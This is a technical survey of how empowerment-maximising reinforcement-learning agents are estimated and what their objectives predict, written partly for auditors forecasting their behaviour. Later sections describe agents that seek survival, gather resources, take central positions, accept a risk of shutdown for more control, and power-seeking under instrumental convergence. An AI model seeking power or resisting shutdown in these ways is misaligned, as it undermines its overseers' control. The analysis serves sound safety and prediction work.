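The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs a probability for every result of every action sequence. Listing these is impractical for a robot with a camera, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels can take $2^{400}$ values. In environments like this, researchers estimate control instead. Most train a neural network to infer what the agent did from what happened next, and reward the agent when the network is right. Others approximate the dynamics around the current state by a linear system, whose channel capacity has a known formula. Either way, the agent maximises the estimate, so anyone predicting its behaviour has to account for possible errors in the estimate.

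### Guessing the action from its result

Mutual information is symmetric, so an agent's control over the next state equals the uncertainty about its action that the next state removes:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s)$$

The first term is easy to compute, because the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ supplies the probability of each action. The second requires $p(a\mid s,s')$, the probability that the agent took action $a$ given that it went from $s$ to $s'$. This depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which nobody has. The remedy is to train a network $q(a\mid s,s')$ to guess the action and to put the guess into the formula:

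$$-H(A\mid S',s) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(a\mid s,s')] = \mathbb{E}[\log q(a\mid s,s')] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(a\mid s,s')}{q(a\mid s,s')}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the actions that the policy chooses and the states that follow. The last term is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and never negative. Substituting gives

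$$I(A;S'\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid s,s') - \log \pi(a\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a\mid s,s')\,\|\,q(a\mid s,s')\big)$$

Dropping the divergence from the right-hand side leaves a quantity that can never exceed the true mutual information. This is the *variational lower bound*, which David Barber and Felix Agakov derived in the early 2000s. Training $q$ to give high probability to the actions the agent took shrinks the divergence and tightens the bound. Belikov points out that this training needs only a record of the agent's past transitions.

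In the box with two buttons, two lamps and 10% swapping, pressing the buttons equally often gives 0.53 bits of mutual information. When the left lamp lights, the probability that the left button was pressed is 90%. Suppose that $q$ gives 70% instead. The average of $\log_2 q$ is then $0.9\log_2 0.7 + 0.1\log_2 0.3 = -0.64$, so the bound is $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ bits. The 0.17-bit shortfall is the divergence. Overconfidence can lower the bound more. If $q$ gives 99.9%, $\log_2 q$ is about $-10$ on each swap, and the bound drops almost to zero.

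The quantity inside the average can serve directly as the reward for a single step:

$$r = \log q(a\mid s,s') - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The agent scores best when it takes an action that it rarely takes and the result still gives the action away. In the box, with an exact $q$, an ordinary press pays 0.85 bits and a swapped one costs 2.32 bits, which averages out at 0.53. For one-step control, Belikov sums up the relation to empowerment as

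$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;\le\; I_\pi(A;S'\mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

where $I_\pi$ is the mutual information under the agent's current policy. The estimate can therefore fall short because $q$ guesses badly, or because the policy doesn't mix its actions in the way that achieves the capacity.

With continuous actions, such as forces, a policy can also raise $H(A\mid s)$ by spreading its actions over an ever wider range. Designers have to cap the range or the spread, and the cap becomes part of the objective.

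### From action sequences to skills

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied the bound to whole sequences of actions. The agent received only pixels as input. One network predicted a five-step sequence from the first and last states, one action at a time, while others learned which sequences to try and how to estimate each state's empowerment. The computation needed for each prediction grows only linearly with the sequence's length.

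The estimates were checked against exact values from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in worlds of at most 400 states. Both methods gave the highest values at the centre of an open room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, a straight line fitted to the estimates had a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.90. The agreement is good, but it was tested only in worlds small enough for the exact calculation, where the estimate isn't needed.

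In larger worlds, Mohamed and Rezende could judge their method only by how the agents behaved. An agent in a maze filling with lava walled itself off with bricks, and another fled from a predator. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest at the door. The method has not carried over well to harder control problems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues ran it as a baseline on a simulated ant, but training was unstable and the ant hardly moved.

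Mohamed and Rezende's action sequences are open-loop, so their method underestimates control wherever the agent needs to react. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) replaced the sequence with a code for a reactive policy. The agent draws a code $z$ and follows the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ until it chooses to stop. A network $q$ then predicts the code from the first and last states, $s_0$ and $s_f$. The reward is $\log q(z\mid s_0,s_f) - \log p(z\mid s_0)$, which is the same bound with the code in place of the action. In a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, where random pushes disturbed the agent, 25-step sequences gave it control over the equivalent of 4.7 states, compared with 45.9 for reactive policies.

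Another test checked whether the estimate excludes variation the agent doesn't control. The agent saw a pair of handwritten digits and could step either digit up or down, but the handwritten sample shown for each digit was picked at random from thousands. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The estimate was equivalent to 99.5 states.

Both results come from a variant without codes, in which one network chooses each action and another, given the final observation, guesses what that action was. Gregor and colleagues used this variant because the version with codes failed when they implemented it with neural networks. They attributed the failure to a reward that kept changing as $q$ learned and to the agent's tendency to avoid new places, discussed below.

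### DIAYN and the constant that keeps an agent alive

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, got skill discovery with codes to work on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, changes three things. The network guesses the code from every state along the way instead of only the last one. The probabilities $p(z)$ stay fixed and equal. The training also pays for randomness in the actions, which pushes skills apart, since a skill that acts randomly close to another one is easy to mistake for it. The main reward is

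$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With 50 equally likely codes, $-\log_2 p(z)$ is $\log_2 50 = 5.64$ bits. Since $\log q$ is never above zero, the reward in any state is at most 5.64 bits, however much control the robot has there.

Fixing $p(z)$ kept training from narrowing to fewer skills. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the program learn $p(z)$, as in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, it sampled the most distinctive skills more and more often, the rest stopped getting any training, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

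Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. An ant-like robot with 111 observed variables learned to jump and to walk in many curves, but never in a straight line. The pairing of codes with behaviours is arbitrary.

Deleting $\log p(z)$ from the reward can change what the agent learns, even though the term doesn't depend on anything the agent does. This happens when episodes can end early, for example when a robot falls over. Without the term, every reward is zero or negative, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as possible. With it, the reward is positive in any state from which $q$ guesses $z$ better than chance, so the agent gains by staying alive. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the term for this reason and suggest removing it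 in tasks where a quick end is desirable. An auditor therefore has to check whether the term is present before applying the argument that control-seeking agents avoid death to skill learning.

### Skills that are predictable and skills that travel

A skill only needs to be recognisable to earn the DIAYN reward, and a small difference from the other skills is enough. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and observes its position. Each skill can keep the agent in its own slice of the disc, close to the centre. An exact $q$ then recovers every code and the reward is at its maximum, although the agent has gone almost nowhere.

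Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, turned the guess around. In their method, DADS, the network $q(s'\mid s,z)$ predicts the next state from the current state and the code. The reward compares that prediction with the average prediction for $L$ other codes drawn at random:

$$r = \log \frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

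A skill scores well if its results are predictable and differ from those of other skills. The denominator in the reward approximates $p(s'\mid s)$, which nobody can compute. Averaging over a limited number of codes tends to make the denominator's logarithm too small and the reward too large, so the reward is no longer guaranteed to stay below the true mutual information. Predicting a state is also usually harder than guessing a code, especially if the state is an image.

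DADS gives the developer a model that predicts what each skill does. Sharma and colleagues used this model to plan for new tasks by searching for a sequence of skill codes whose predicted results scored well. A simulated humanoid followed a series of goals this way with no further training. An auditor could use the same model to forecast where a skill will take the robot, at least in the kinds of states that occurred in training. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied a more data-efficient version of DADS to a small, physical four-legged robot.

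For Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, the trouble with small differences lay in mutual information itself, which depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable and takes no account of how far apart they are. METRA measures distance in time, as the smallest number of steps from one state to another. It learns a map $\phi$ from states to points, under the constraint that states one step apart lie at most one unit apart on the map. Each code is a direction $z$ on this map, and the agent's reward is its progress in that direction:

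$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

The seven-cell corridor shows how METRA's reward differs from mutual information. Suppose an agent in cell 4 has two codes, $+1$ and $-1$, and $\phi$ is the cell number. One pair of skills steps to cells 3 and 5 and stops, while another walks to cells 1 and 7. The final cell reveals the code in both cases, so both pairs achieve 1 bit, but each skill earns a METRA reward of 1 in the first pair and 3 in the second. A ten-setting dial that is always within reach offers 3.32 bits, but no two settings are more than one step apart, so METRA gives little reward for turning it. Someone who predicts a METRA agent's behaviour by counting bits will therefore overestimate how much it turns the dial and underestimate how far it travels.

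With this reward, Park and colleagues reported the first varied walking and running skills learned from camera images on a simulated quadruped and humanoid.

*Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) kept METRA's map $\phi$ but went back to a bound on mutual information. Its method, contrastive successor features, gives each code the score $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$ and trains $\phi$ so that the code the agent used outscores other codes drawn at random. Training $\phi$ this way removes the separate optimisation that METRA needs to enforce its distance constraint. A second network, $\psi(s,a,z)$, predicts the discounted total of future changes in $\phi$, and the policy learns to choose actions for which $\psi^\top z$ is large. However, the policy's reward contains only the score of the code the agent used. The comparison with other codes affects the policy only through $\phi$, so even here the agent maximises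 something other than the bound.

Current work on large environments starts from contrastive successor features. Ji and colleagues build on them but train the classifier on states separated by a random number of steps, so that it picks up longer-term influence. When they tried a more flexible classifier in place of the difference $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, training became less stable and the behaviour got worse, because the classifier overfitted the collected data.

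### Skills begin where the designer puts them

Skill discovery maximises effective empowerment from the starting states it is given, but does not search for states with high empowerment. A hiker trained this way would learn distinct routes from wherever they started, but would not learn to climb first to the summit, where empowerment is higher.

A skill may still take an agent out of a confined space. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway and separated in the room, because an agent that accepts low rewards early on can collect high ones later. But the agent left the hallway because its skills were easier to tell apart in the room. It got no reward for standing in the doorway, where it could still reach the whole room.

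A developer who wants an agent that seeks out empowered states therefore has to add a way to turn skills into an estimate of empowerment, such as the 2026 method described in the next section. Ji and colleagues found that it wasn't enough to train skills from the usual starting states and train a state-seeking policy separately. The skills looked sensible, but the state-seeking policy didn't reliably reach the centre of the ant's arena or the cubes in front of the gripper. Presumably the skills had been trained too little from other states to be much use for estimating empowerment there.

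### Errors in the guess become incentives

By the identity above, the average reward equals the true mutual information minus the KL divergence. A policy can raise this reward either by gaining control or by behaving in ways that make $q$'s predictions more accurate, and training does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose an agent can choose between the familiar box, with its 10% swapping, and a new box that never swaps. The new box offers a full bit of control, but $q$ has been trained on little data from it and assigns only 60% probability to the button the agent pressed. Pressing the buttons equally often therefore earns a reward of $1 + \log_2 0.6 = 0.26$ bits at the new box and 0.53 bits at the old one, so the agent stays with the old box even though it gives less control.

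The estimate penalizes unfamiliar states most, because $q$ has had little training there. With 50 codes, a $q$ that gives the correct code a probability of 1% produces a reward of $\log_2 0.01 + 5.64 = -1$ bit. Gregor and colleagues described this problem in their own algorithm, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of methods, calls it the principal issue with that approach. The problem can sustain itself, because the low reward discourages the visits that $q$ needs to improve. The variant without codes partly avoids this by also training $q$ on random exploration. An agent's habit of keeping to one area may therefore come from a weakness in the estimator and disappear with more training, so it gives an auditor only weak evidence that the agent will stay there.

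The estimate can also be too high. The bound holds on average over fresh experience, but if $q$ has memorised its training data, the average over those data can exceed the true value. In the ant experiment that counted control over all 42 variables, Ji and colleagues found that one version of their classifier and the policies overfitted to tiny movements. The estimated mutual information was high, but the behaviour was meaningless. Belikov expects a similar problem when a classifier sees several moments of a skill at once, since a robot can then earn reward by waving its arms in patterns that are easy to tell apart.

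Contrastive methods also depend on which wrong futures they use for comparison. If a network has to match a state and an action to the correct future, and the wrong futures come from all over the data, it may succeed without using the action. Belikov's example is a strategy game in which the correct future shows nearly the same base a few seconds later, while the wrong ones show other maps and other armies. The agent is then rewarded for a predictable future, whether or not its actions caused it. The estimate measures control only if the wrong futures are ones the agent could have reached from the same state by acting differently.

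Developers can make another mistake when a reward covers several steps. The formula uses the probability of the whole action sequence given only the starting state. If the policy reacts to events, calculating this probability means averaging over everything that might happen along the way, so a developer may be tempted to multiply the step-by-step probabilities instead. Belikov shows that the two calculations reward different behaviour. In one example, a dealer stacks random cards on a table, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. The full calculation credits the robot with one bit per card because the waves can be worked out from the stack, even though the robot is only copying. The short cut gives no reward for copying, because each card determines the wave. If the robot also has a notebook, the short cut rewards it for filling the pages with random symbols.

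### How large an estimate can get

A contrastive network picks the true partner out of $N$ candidates. With *InfoNCE*, the usual training loss for this task, the bound is

$$I \ge \log N - \text{loss}$$

The loss is never negative, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log N$. With a batch of 256, the limit is 8 bits. If one state offers 9 bits of control and another offers 20, the estimate can't separate them, and an agent trained to maximize it has no reason to prefer the second. Raising the limit to 20 bits requires a batch of about a million. A fixed number of skill codes limits the estimate in the same way.

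Part of the difficulty lies in the data, whichever method a developer uses. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that takes $N$ independent samples and reports a number that, with 99% confidence, lies at or below the true mutual information, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that for $N$ of at least 50, this number will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no greater than

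$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}, \quad\text{or about}\quad 2\log_2 N + 7.2 \text{ bits}$$

A million samples can therefore support a claim of about 47 bits. A claim of 100 bits would take some 90 trillion.

The reason is that a sample can miss rare events. An event with a probability of one in $N$ is absent from $N$ samples at least a quarter of the time. For any distribution with a large divergence, McAllester and Stratos use this to build a second one that differs only by such rare events and has a divergence of at most $\ln N$. The two often can't be told apart from the samples, so a procedure that is right about both has to report a small number. Their result also overturned the claim that MINE, a popular neural estimator, gives accurate values from a moderate number of samples, and they found the error in its published proof.

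In response to this limit, McAllester and Stratos propose estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting. This can produce large values from a feasible number of samples, but the result is not guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the problem as a need for samples exponential in the mutual information, and instead measures a quantity that depends on distances. METRA builds on that measure. A developer can also make assumptions about the distribution, since the theorem covers only procedures that make none.

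The limit hardly affects training with 50 codes, where the true value is at most 5.64 bits, but it matters when someone cites samples as evidence that an agent has hundreds of bits of control.

An auditor often needs an upper bound on the agent's control over something, which a lower bound cannot provide at any sample size. A low estimate may mean that the agent has little control, that $q$ predicts poorly, or that the policy doesn't yet use all the control available to the agent.

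### Linearising the dynamics

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, do assume something about the distribution. Their method applies to systems whose equations of motion are known or can be learned, and it needs no guessing network. From a starting state $x_0$ the calculation runs as follows:

1. Follow the path that the system would take with no action and no noise.
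2. Differentiate along this path to find how much a small push at each moment would shift the final state. Collect the answers in a matrix $F$.
3. Treat the shift as $\delta x = F\,\delta a + \text{noise}$, with Gaussian pushes $\delta a$ and Gaussian noise. This is a linear Gaussian channel, which information theorists have long known how to solve.
4. Use the singular values of $F$ to split the channel into independent directions. Each has a gain $\rho_i$, which says how strongly a push in that direction shows up in the final state.
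5. Divide the available power $P$ among the directions so as to maximise the total:

$$C(x_0) = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \frac12 \sum_i \log\big(1 + \rho_i\,\sigma_i\big)$$

The last step is solved by *water-filling*, which works like pouring an amount $P$ of water into a tank whose floor has height $1/\rho_i$ in direction $i$. The depth of water above each part of the floor is the power $\sigma_i$ for that direction, and parts that stand above the surface get none. With gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the water settles at a height of 1.125. The strong direction gets 0.875 and the weak one 0.125, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. An even split would give 1.08 bits. If the total power drops below 0.75, all of it goes to the strong direction.

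Tiomkin and colleagues tested a greedy agent on a pendulum that started out hanging down. The motor could exert at most 1 newton-metre, while gravity exerted up to 9.8, so the agent couldn't lift the pendulum directly. With a horizon of half a second, it swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with small corrections. Small pushes have their largest effects near the upright position, so empowerment is highest there. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a cart. It can be extended to several agents, as a later section explains.

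The approximation ignores everything that depends on a large push or large noise. A heavy switch that needs a firm press does not respond to a slight one, so its derivative is zero and the calculation gives it no value. A wall half a metre away does not affect the derivatives either, although it limits where a strong push can send the agent. The estimate can therefore be higher or lower than the true empowerment, and the calculation does not show which. The method also fixes the sequence of pushes in advance, so it leaves out the benefit of reacting. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that the greedy version could control something as complex as a humanoid robot.

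LatentGCE, an earlier method, learns the model for its Gaussian-channel calculation from experience. In tests by Ji and colleagues, a simulated ant trained with LatentGCE stayed almost still when the reward measured control over all its variables. When the reward measured control over only a ball's position, the ant sometimes reached the ball and kicked it into a corner, where the ant should have had less control over it.

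A developer who relies on linearised values can check them in a simulator by applying full-strength actions from a sample of states, including some beside walls, doors and switches, and comparing the results with those that $F$ predicts.

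## What can be predicted from the objective

Researchers had long expected control-seeking agents to stay alive, gather resources, move to central places and reshape their surroundings. Each prediction depends on both the objective and an assumption about the environment, which a forecaster has to check.

### Four predictions and their assumptions

Death leaves an agent with zero bits, and empowerment is never negative, so an agent that adds it up over time cannot gain by dying. It may still risk death for more control. Suppose that it has $E_1$ bits at every step if it stays where it is, and that a gamble either kills it, with probability $p$, or gives it $E_2$ bits at every step from then on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, staying is worth $E_1/(1-\gamma)$ and gambling is worth $(1-p)E_2/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent gambles whenever

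$$p < 1 - \frac{E_1}{E_2}$$

An agent with 2 bits of empowerment would accept up to a one-in-three risk of death for a chance at 3 bits. The same applies to the risk of being switched off, if training gives no reward for the steps after a shutdown.

The formula also counts death as an outcome. An agent next to a cliff can reach one more distinguishable state, being dead at the bottom, than it could if the cliff were a wall. It won't jump, because its empowerment would then be zero permanently, but it has a slight incentive to stand near the edge.

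Resources raise empowerment if they let the agent reach states it otherwise couldn't. Suppose an agent holds $m$ pieces of wood and can turn each piece into a tool or a fence post, one piece per step, or leave it unused. It can then produce $(m+1)(m+2)/2$ different results, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits with one piece, 2.58 with two and 6.04 with ten. Each extra piece adds less than the one before. With a horizon of ten steps, an eleventh piece adds nothing because the agent has no time to use it, so the horizon limits how much this agent gains by hoarding.

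The prediction about central places is based on the fact that an agent at the edge of a space can reach fewer states, as in the end cells of the corridor. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv linked empowerment to the centrality of a state in 2008, and Jung and colleagues suggested in 2011 that empowerment might identify "gateway" states. Ji and colleagues say that nobody had proved the connection before their paper, *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

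The fourth prediction follows because the state includes the agent's surroundings as well as its position. If moving a block leaves the agent with more reachable futures, moving it raises empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani saw agents do this in small block worlds in 2014. Whether an agent builds a shelter depends on how the walls change the number of futures it can reach. Suppose an agent in the open has 25 reachable futures, an approaching enemy would cut these to 4, and a shelter would leave 9 whether or not the enemy comes. Building the shelter then raises empowerment by $\log_2(9/4) = 1.17$ bits if the enemy is coming and lowers it by $\log_2(25/9) = 1.47$ bits if there is no enemy.

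### The radius of what an agent can reach

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues give "central" an exact meaning. Take a starting state $s$ and any policy from it. Stop the agent at a random time set by the discount factor, and write down the probability of finding it in each state. Every policy gives one such distribution, and together they form a set $\mathcal{P}(s)$. The theorem is

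$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_{q}\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $q$ is a guess about where the agent will be, made without knowing its policy. The maximum is the distance from this guess to the furthest distribution that any policy can produce, and the minimum is the smallest value of that distance over all guesses. Empowerment is therefore the radius of the reachable set, measured by KL divergence.

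For the summit with four trails, ignoring the time spent walking, the best guess gives each valley a probability of 25%. Each trail leads to one valley for certain, so every trail is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits from the guess. Ji and colleagues prove that all the skills in an optimal set lie at the same distance from the centre. Each skill also sits at a corner of the reachable set.

A state with a large radius need not be in the middle of the map. Ji and colleagues built a five-by-five grid with a hallway, where the agent starts at the bottom and needs a key from the top to enter certain areas. The middle square lies between the start and the key, but the trained agent picks up the key before settling in the middle. A prediction based only on the floor plan would have been right about the final square but would have left out the trip to get the key.

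The calculation is approximate even in grids this small, because a grid with 25 cells and five actions can have up to $5^{25}$ (about $3 \times 10^{17}$) corners. Ji and colleagues drew 500 or 1,000 random rewards for each starting state, found the policy that maximises each one, and ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on the resulting corners. Missing corners can only lower the result, so the published maps show lower bounds.

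### Doorways and the discount factor

The same paper also expresses empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts from $s$, hoping to finish in a particular state $s_+$. Let $T(s_+)$ be the average number of attempts it needs if it draws a new skill at random each time, and $T(s_+\mid z)$ the number if it always runs skill $z$. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log T(s_+) - \log T(s_+\mid z)\big]$$

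where the average runs over skills and the states in which they finish. A hiker who picks trails at random needs four attempts on average to reach a given valley, while one who knows the trail needs one. The saving is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

Doorways score highly because an agent standing between two rooms determines which one it ends up in by committing to "left" or "right". When the agent is deep inside one room, most of its choices lead to places in that room.

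The discount factor determines whether the agent's influence extends far enough for a doorway to matter. In the grid described earlier, the doorway was in a corner, and raising the discount from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the highest-valued cells to it. In a second eight-by-eight grid, the doorway was in the centre, and Ji and colleagues found the highest values around it at both discounts. If a developer raises the discount, an auditor therefore has reason to recheck gates and passages that were previously too far away to attract the agent.

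### Bits of control and usefulness for later goals

Salge and colleagues had conjectured that empowerment prepares an agent for a wide range of goals. Ji and colleagues proved a limited version. An agent has learned a set of skills from state $s$. Someone then assigns a reward to every state at random, independently and with no preference for any state, and the agent runs whichever of its skills has the highest expected reward. Averaged over random rewards, it earns

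$$J(s) \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8$$

with the mutual information in nats. This guarantees about 0.34 units of reward per bit. The rewards in the theorem have a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states, if all states get equal weight.

The lower bound on reward is often far below what the agent can earn. If the agent can go at will to any of four places, the bound is 0.69 and the average reward is 2.06. With 100 places, the bound is about 2.3 and the average reward is about 25. Ji and colleagues confirm that the bound loosens as the number of places grows and tightens as the agent gains more control over where it ends up.

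A state with more bits can also prepare an agent less well. In the paper's example, an agent at one start can reach either of two places with certainty, which is 1 bit. At another start it can choose among three places, but it ends up in the one it chose only 77% of the time, which is 0.57 bits. By the paper's definition of $J$, the second start earns 0.95 and the first 0.80. But this definition gives larger rewards to the world with three places. With the same reward variance in both worlds, the first start is slightly ahead, at 0.56 to 0.55. The conclusion still holds if the 77% is raised to 80%, because the second start is then ahead again, at 0.59, with only 0.66 bits.

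In continuous spaces, the gap between a machine's empowerment and how much that control helps it earn reward can grow without limit. Suppose a machine can set a pointer to any of 1,024 positions inside a circle with a radius of one millimetre. With a discount factor of 0.95, its empowerment is $0.95 \times \log_2 1024 = 9.5$ bits. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, the best position earns at most 0.0019 units more than the worst, after discounting. Adding positions within the circle increases empowerment but doesn't raise that limit. If the machine can choose any point in the circle exactly, its empowerment is infinite, but its choice still changes the reward by at most 0.0019 units.

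Ji and colleagues also construct a discrete case in which empowerment is arbitrarily large but adaptation is zero, because the rewards vary only in ways that the agent's skills don't affect. High empowerment is therefore weak evidence that an agent could pursue whatever goal it is later given. It would be equally weak to infer from low empowerment that an agent is harmless, since one bit of control may be enough to open or close a valve.

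### How the large test worked

*Scaling Empowered Agents* tested the predictions on learned agents in larger environments. Ji and colleagues call their method SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains a state-seeking policy and a skill policy together:

1. The state-seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. The program draws a random skill code, and the skill policy follows that code for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the game.
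3. As in other skill discovery, the skill policy earns a reward when a classifier can recover the code from the states that follow.
4. The program averages the predicted future reward of eight random skills from a state. This average estimates the state's empowerment and becomes the reward of the state-seeking policy.

Ji and colleagues prove that, if the classifier is perfect and policy improvement is exact, each round of training can only raise the mutual information. They add that neither condition holds with neural networks, so evidence that training raises it in practice has to come from the experiments.

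Craftax-Classic is a faster version of Crafter. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions.

| Environment | What the reward measured | Steps per run | What the state-seeking policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a walled arena | All 42 variables | 500 million | Went to the central area and stayed |
| Ant in the same arena | The ball's position | 500 million | Went to the ball |
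| Gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | 100 million | Moved behind the cubes and stayed |
| Craftax-Classic | 12 inventory variables | 2 billion | Gathered materials and made tools |

Ji and colleagues trained SEE five times in each environment with different random seeds, and tested each run in 128 new environments. When the objective counted only the ball, the ant learned skills for kicking and dribbling it in different directions, rather than skills for moving itself to different parts of the arena.

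The ant experiments are the clearest large-scale evidence that the choice of measured variables changes behaviour. In the second experiment, however, the ball started at the centre of the arena and the ant started four-fifths of the way there, so going to the ball was nearly the same as going to the centre. The difference in the skills is better evidence than the ant's destination. Starting the ball in a corner would directly test whether the state-seeking policy follows the ball or the open space.

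### Achievements, baselines and variants

Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, none of which counted toward the agent's reward. Ji and colleagues report that the agent unlocked seven or eight per episode after a billion steps. They cite a 2026 paper by Faisal Mohamed and co-authors for the best earlier result by an agent with only intrinsic rewards, which was about 5.5.

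The two agents may not have had the same amount of experience. The published settings list two billion steps per run, but this excludes the simulated steps used to train the classifier, which add 0.9 steps for every step counted. This makes the efficiency comparison uncertain but doesn't change what the agent achieved.

A high achievement count does not show that an agent maximises empowerment, because exploration accounts for part of the score. The full reward subtracts a term that compares the agent's skill with other skills, and SEE phases this term in between 30% and 80% of the way through training. When Ji and colleagues left the term out, the agent explored most and reached more than nine achievements, but its reward no longer estimated empowerment. When they included the term from the start, the agent reached far fewer.

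For comparison, Ji and colleagues ran Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method (three runs) and LatentGCE (five runs) in the ant and gripper environments. Neither reliably reached the places SEE reached. With the gripper, both disturbed the cubes and then failed to stay near them. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code themselves because neither method had a complete public version. When they tested their versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box, with one run for each, LatentGCE found the states with the highest empowerment but the 2015 method did not. Both older methods estimate control using fixed action sequences, whereas SEE uses reactive policies. The comparison therefore shows that SEE works better in the ant and gripper environments, but not which of its differences from the older methods is responsible.

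They also tested variants of SEE, with three runs each. The more flexible classifier described earlier gave higher empowerment estimates for the ant with all variables counted, but the ant ended up farther from the centre. In the ball experiment, the flexible classifier's skills took the ball to 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version.

Another variant of the classifier matters more for prediction. It fixes the starting state, as the definition of empowerment does. This variant worked best in Craftax-Classic, but when all 42 of the ant's variables counted, it overfitted to tiny movements, and the ant hardly moved under its state-seeking policy. The version that reached the centre learned from pairs of states taken anywhere along a skill's path.

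Someone predicting from the definition alone could have expected either result. An ant can bend its legs in distinguishable ways anywhere in the arena, so when all variables count, moving to the centre gives it little extra control. The standard SEE classifier separates skills by how far they move the ant across a learned map of states, and it ignores differences smaller than some added noise. Both features favour lasting movement over twitching. The prediction that the ant goes to the centre therefore depends on the estimator as well as the objective.

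### How far the behaviour supports the predictions

The prediction with the clearest support is that the agent will try to survive. Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the reward in Craftax-Classic because they did not want the agent to learn skills for controlling those levels, for example by lowering its own health. The agent still dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, as one would expect if death ends all control over the inventory. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not the more complex crafting, so a drive to survive doesn't explain everything the control-seeking agent did.

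The evidence on resources depends more on the setup. The reward measured control over the inventory, and an agent with an empty inventory has little to control, so gathering wood follows almost directly from the choice of variables. A stronger test would reward control over something else, such as the terrain, and check whether the agent still collects materials as a means to that control.

Ji and colleagues list building houses among the skills the agent runs after it has gathered materials. The "house" is made of plants and crafting tables, and placing either one uses up items, which changes the inventory and helps the classifier recognise the skill. The agent could therefore have a reason to place these objects even if they gave no protection. Comparing how it places them with and without enemies nearby would help to show whether it does so for protection or to make the skill recognisable.

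The picture of the house and the main pictures of tool use and fighting each come from a single training run, as do the traces of estimated empowerment rising before the switch to skills and the detailed record of one game. In that game, the state-seeking policy collected wood, built a table and made a sword. From that point, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, built a furnace or fought an enemy, depending on the skill it followed. For building, Ji and colleagues also selected episodes from the other four runs and show the objects the agents placed. This shows that all five runs produced some building, but not how often an agent builds or whether the structure usually encloses the agent.

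### Power as a means and control as the goal

The best-known argument that capable agents will seek power concerns agents with other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), define the power of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could collect from it, where the average covers a range of possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

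$V^*_R$ is the best achievable discounted total. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two relevant theorems. Suppose that, after some relabelling of the states, every pattern of future visits available from state $s'$ is also available from state $s$. The first theorem shows that $s$ then has at least as much power as $s'$ for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. The second shows that when actions lead into separate regions, entering the region with more options tends to be optimal.

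In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains the result with an agent that can enter either of two rooms or shut itself down. If the agent values shutdown at 3 and everything in the rooms at 2 or less, it shuts down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in one of the rooms makes it enter that room instead. The rooms contain more states than shutdown does, so most swaps lead the agent to enter a room.

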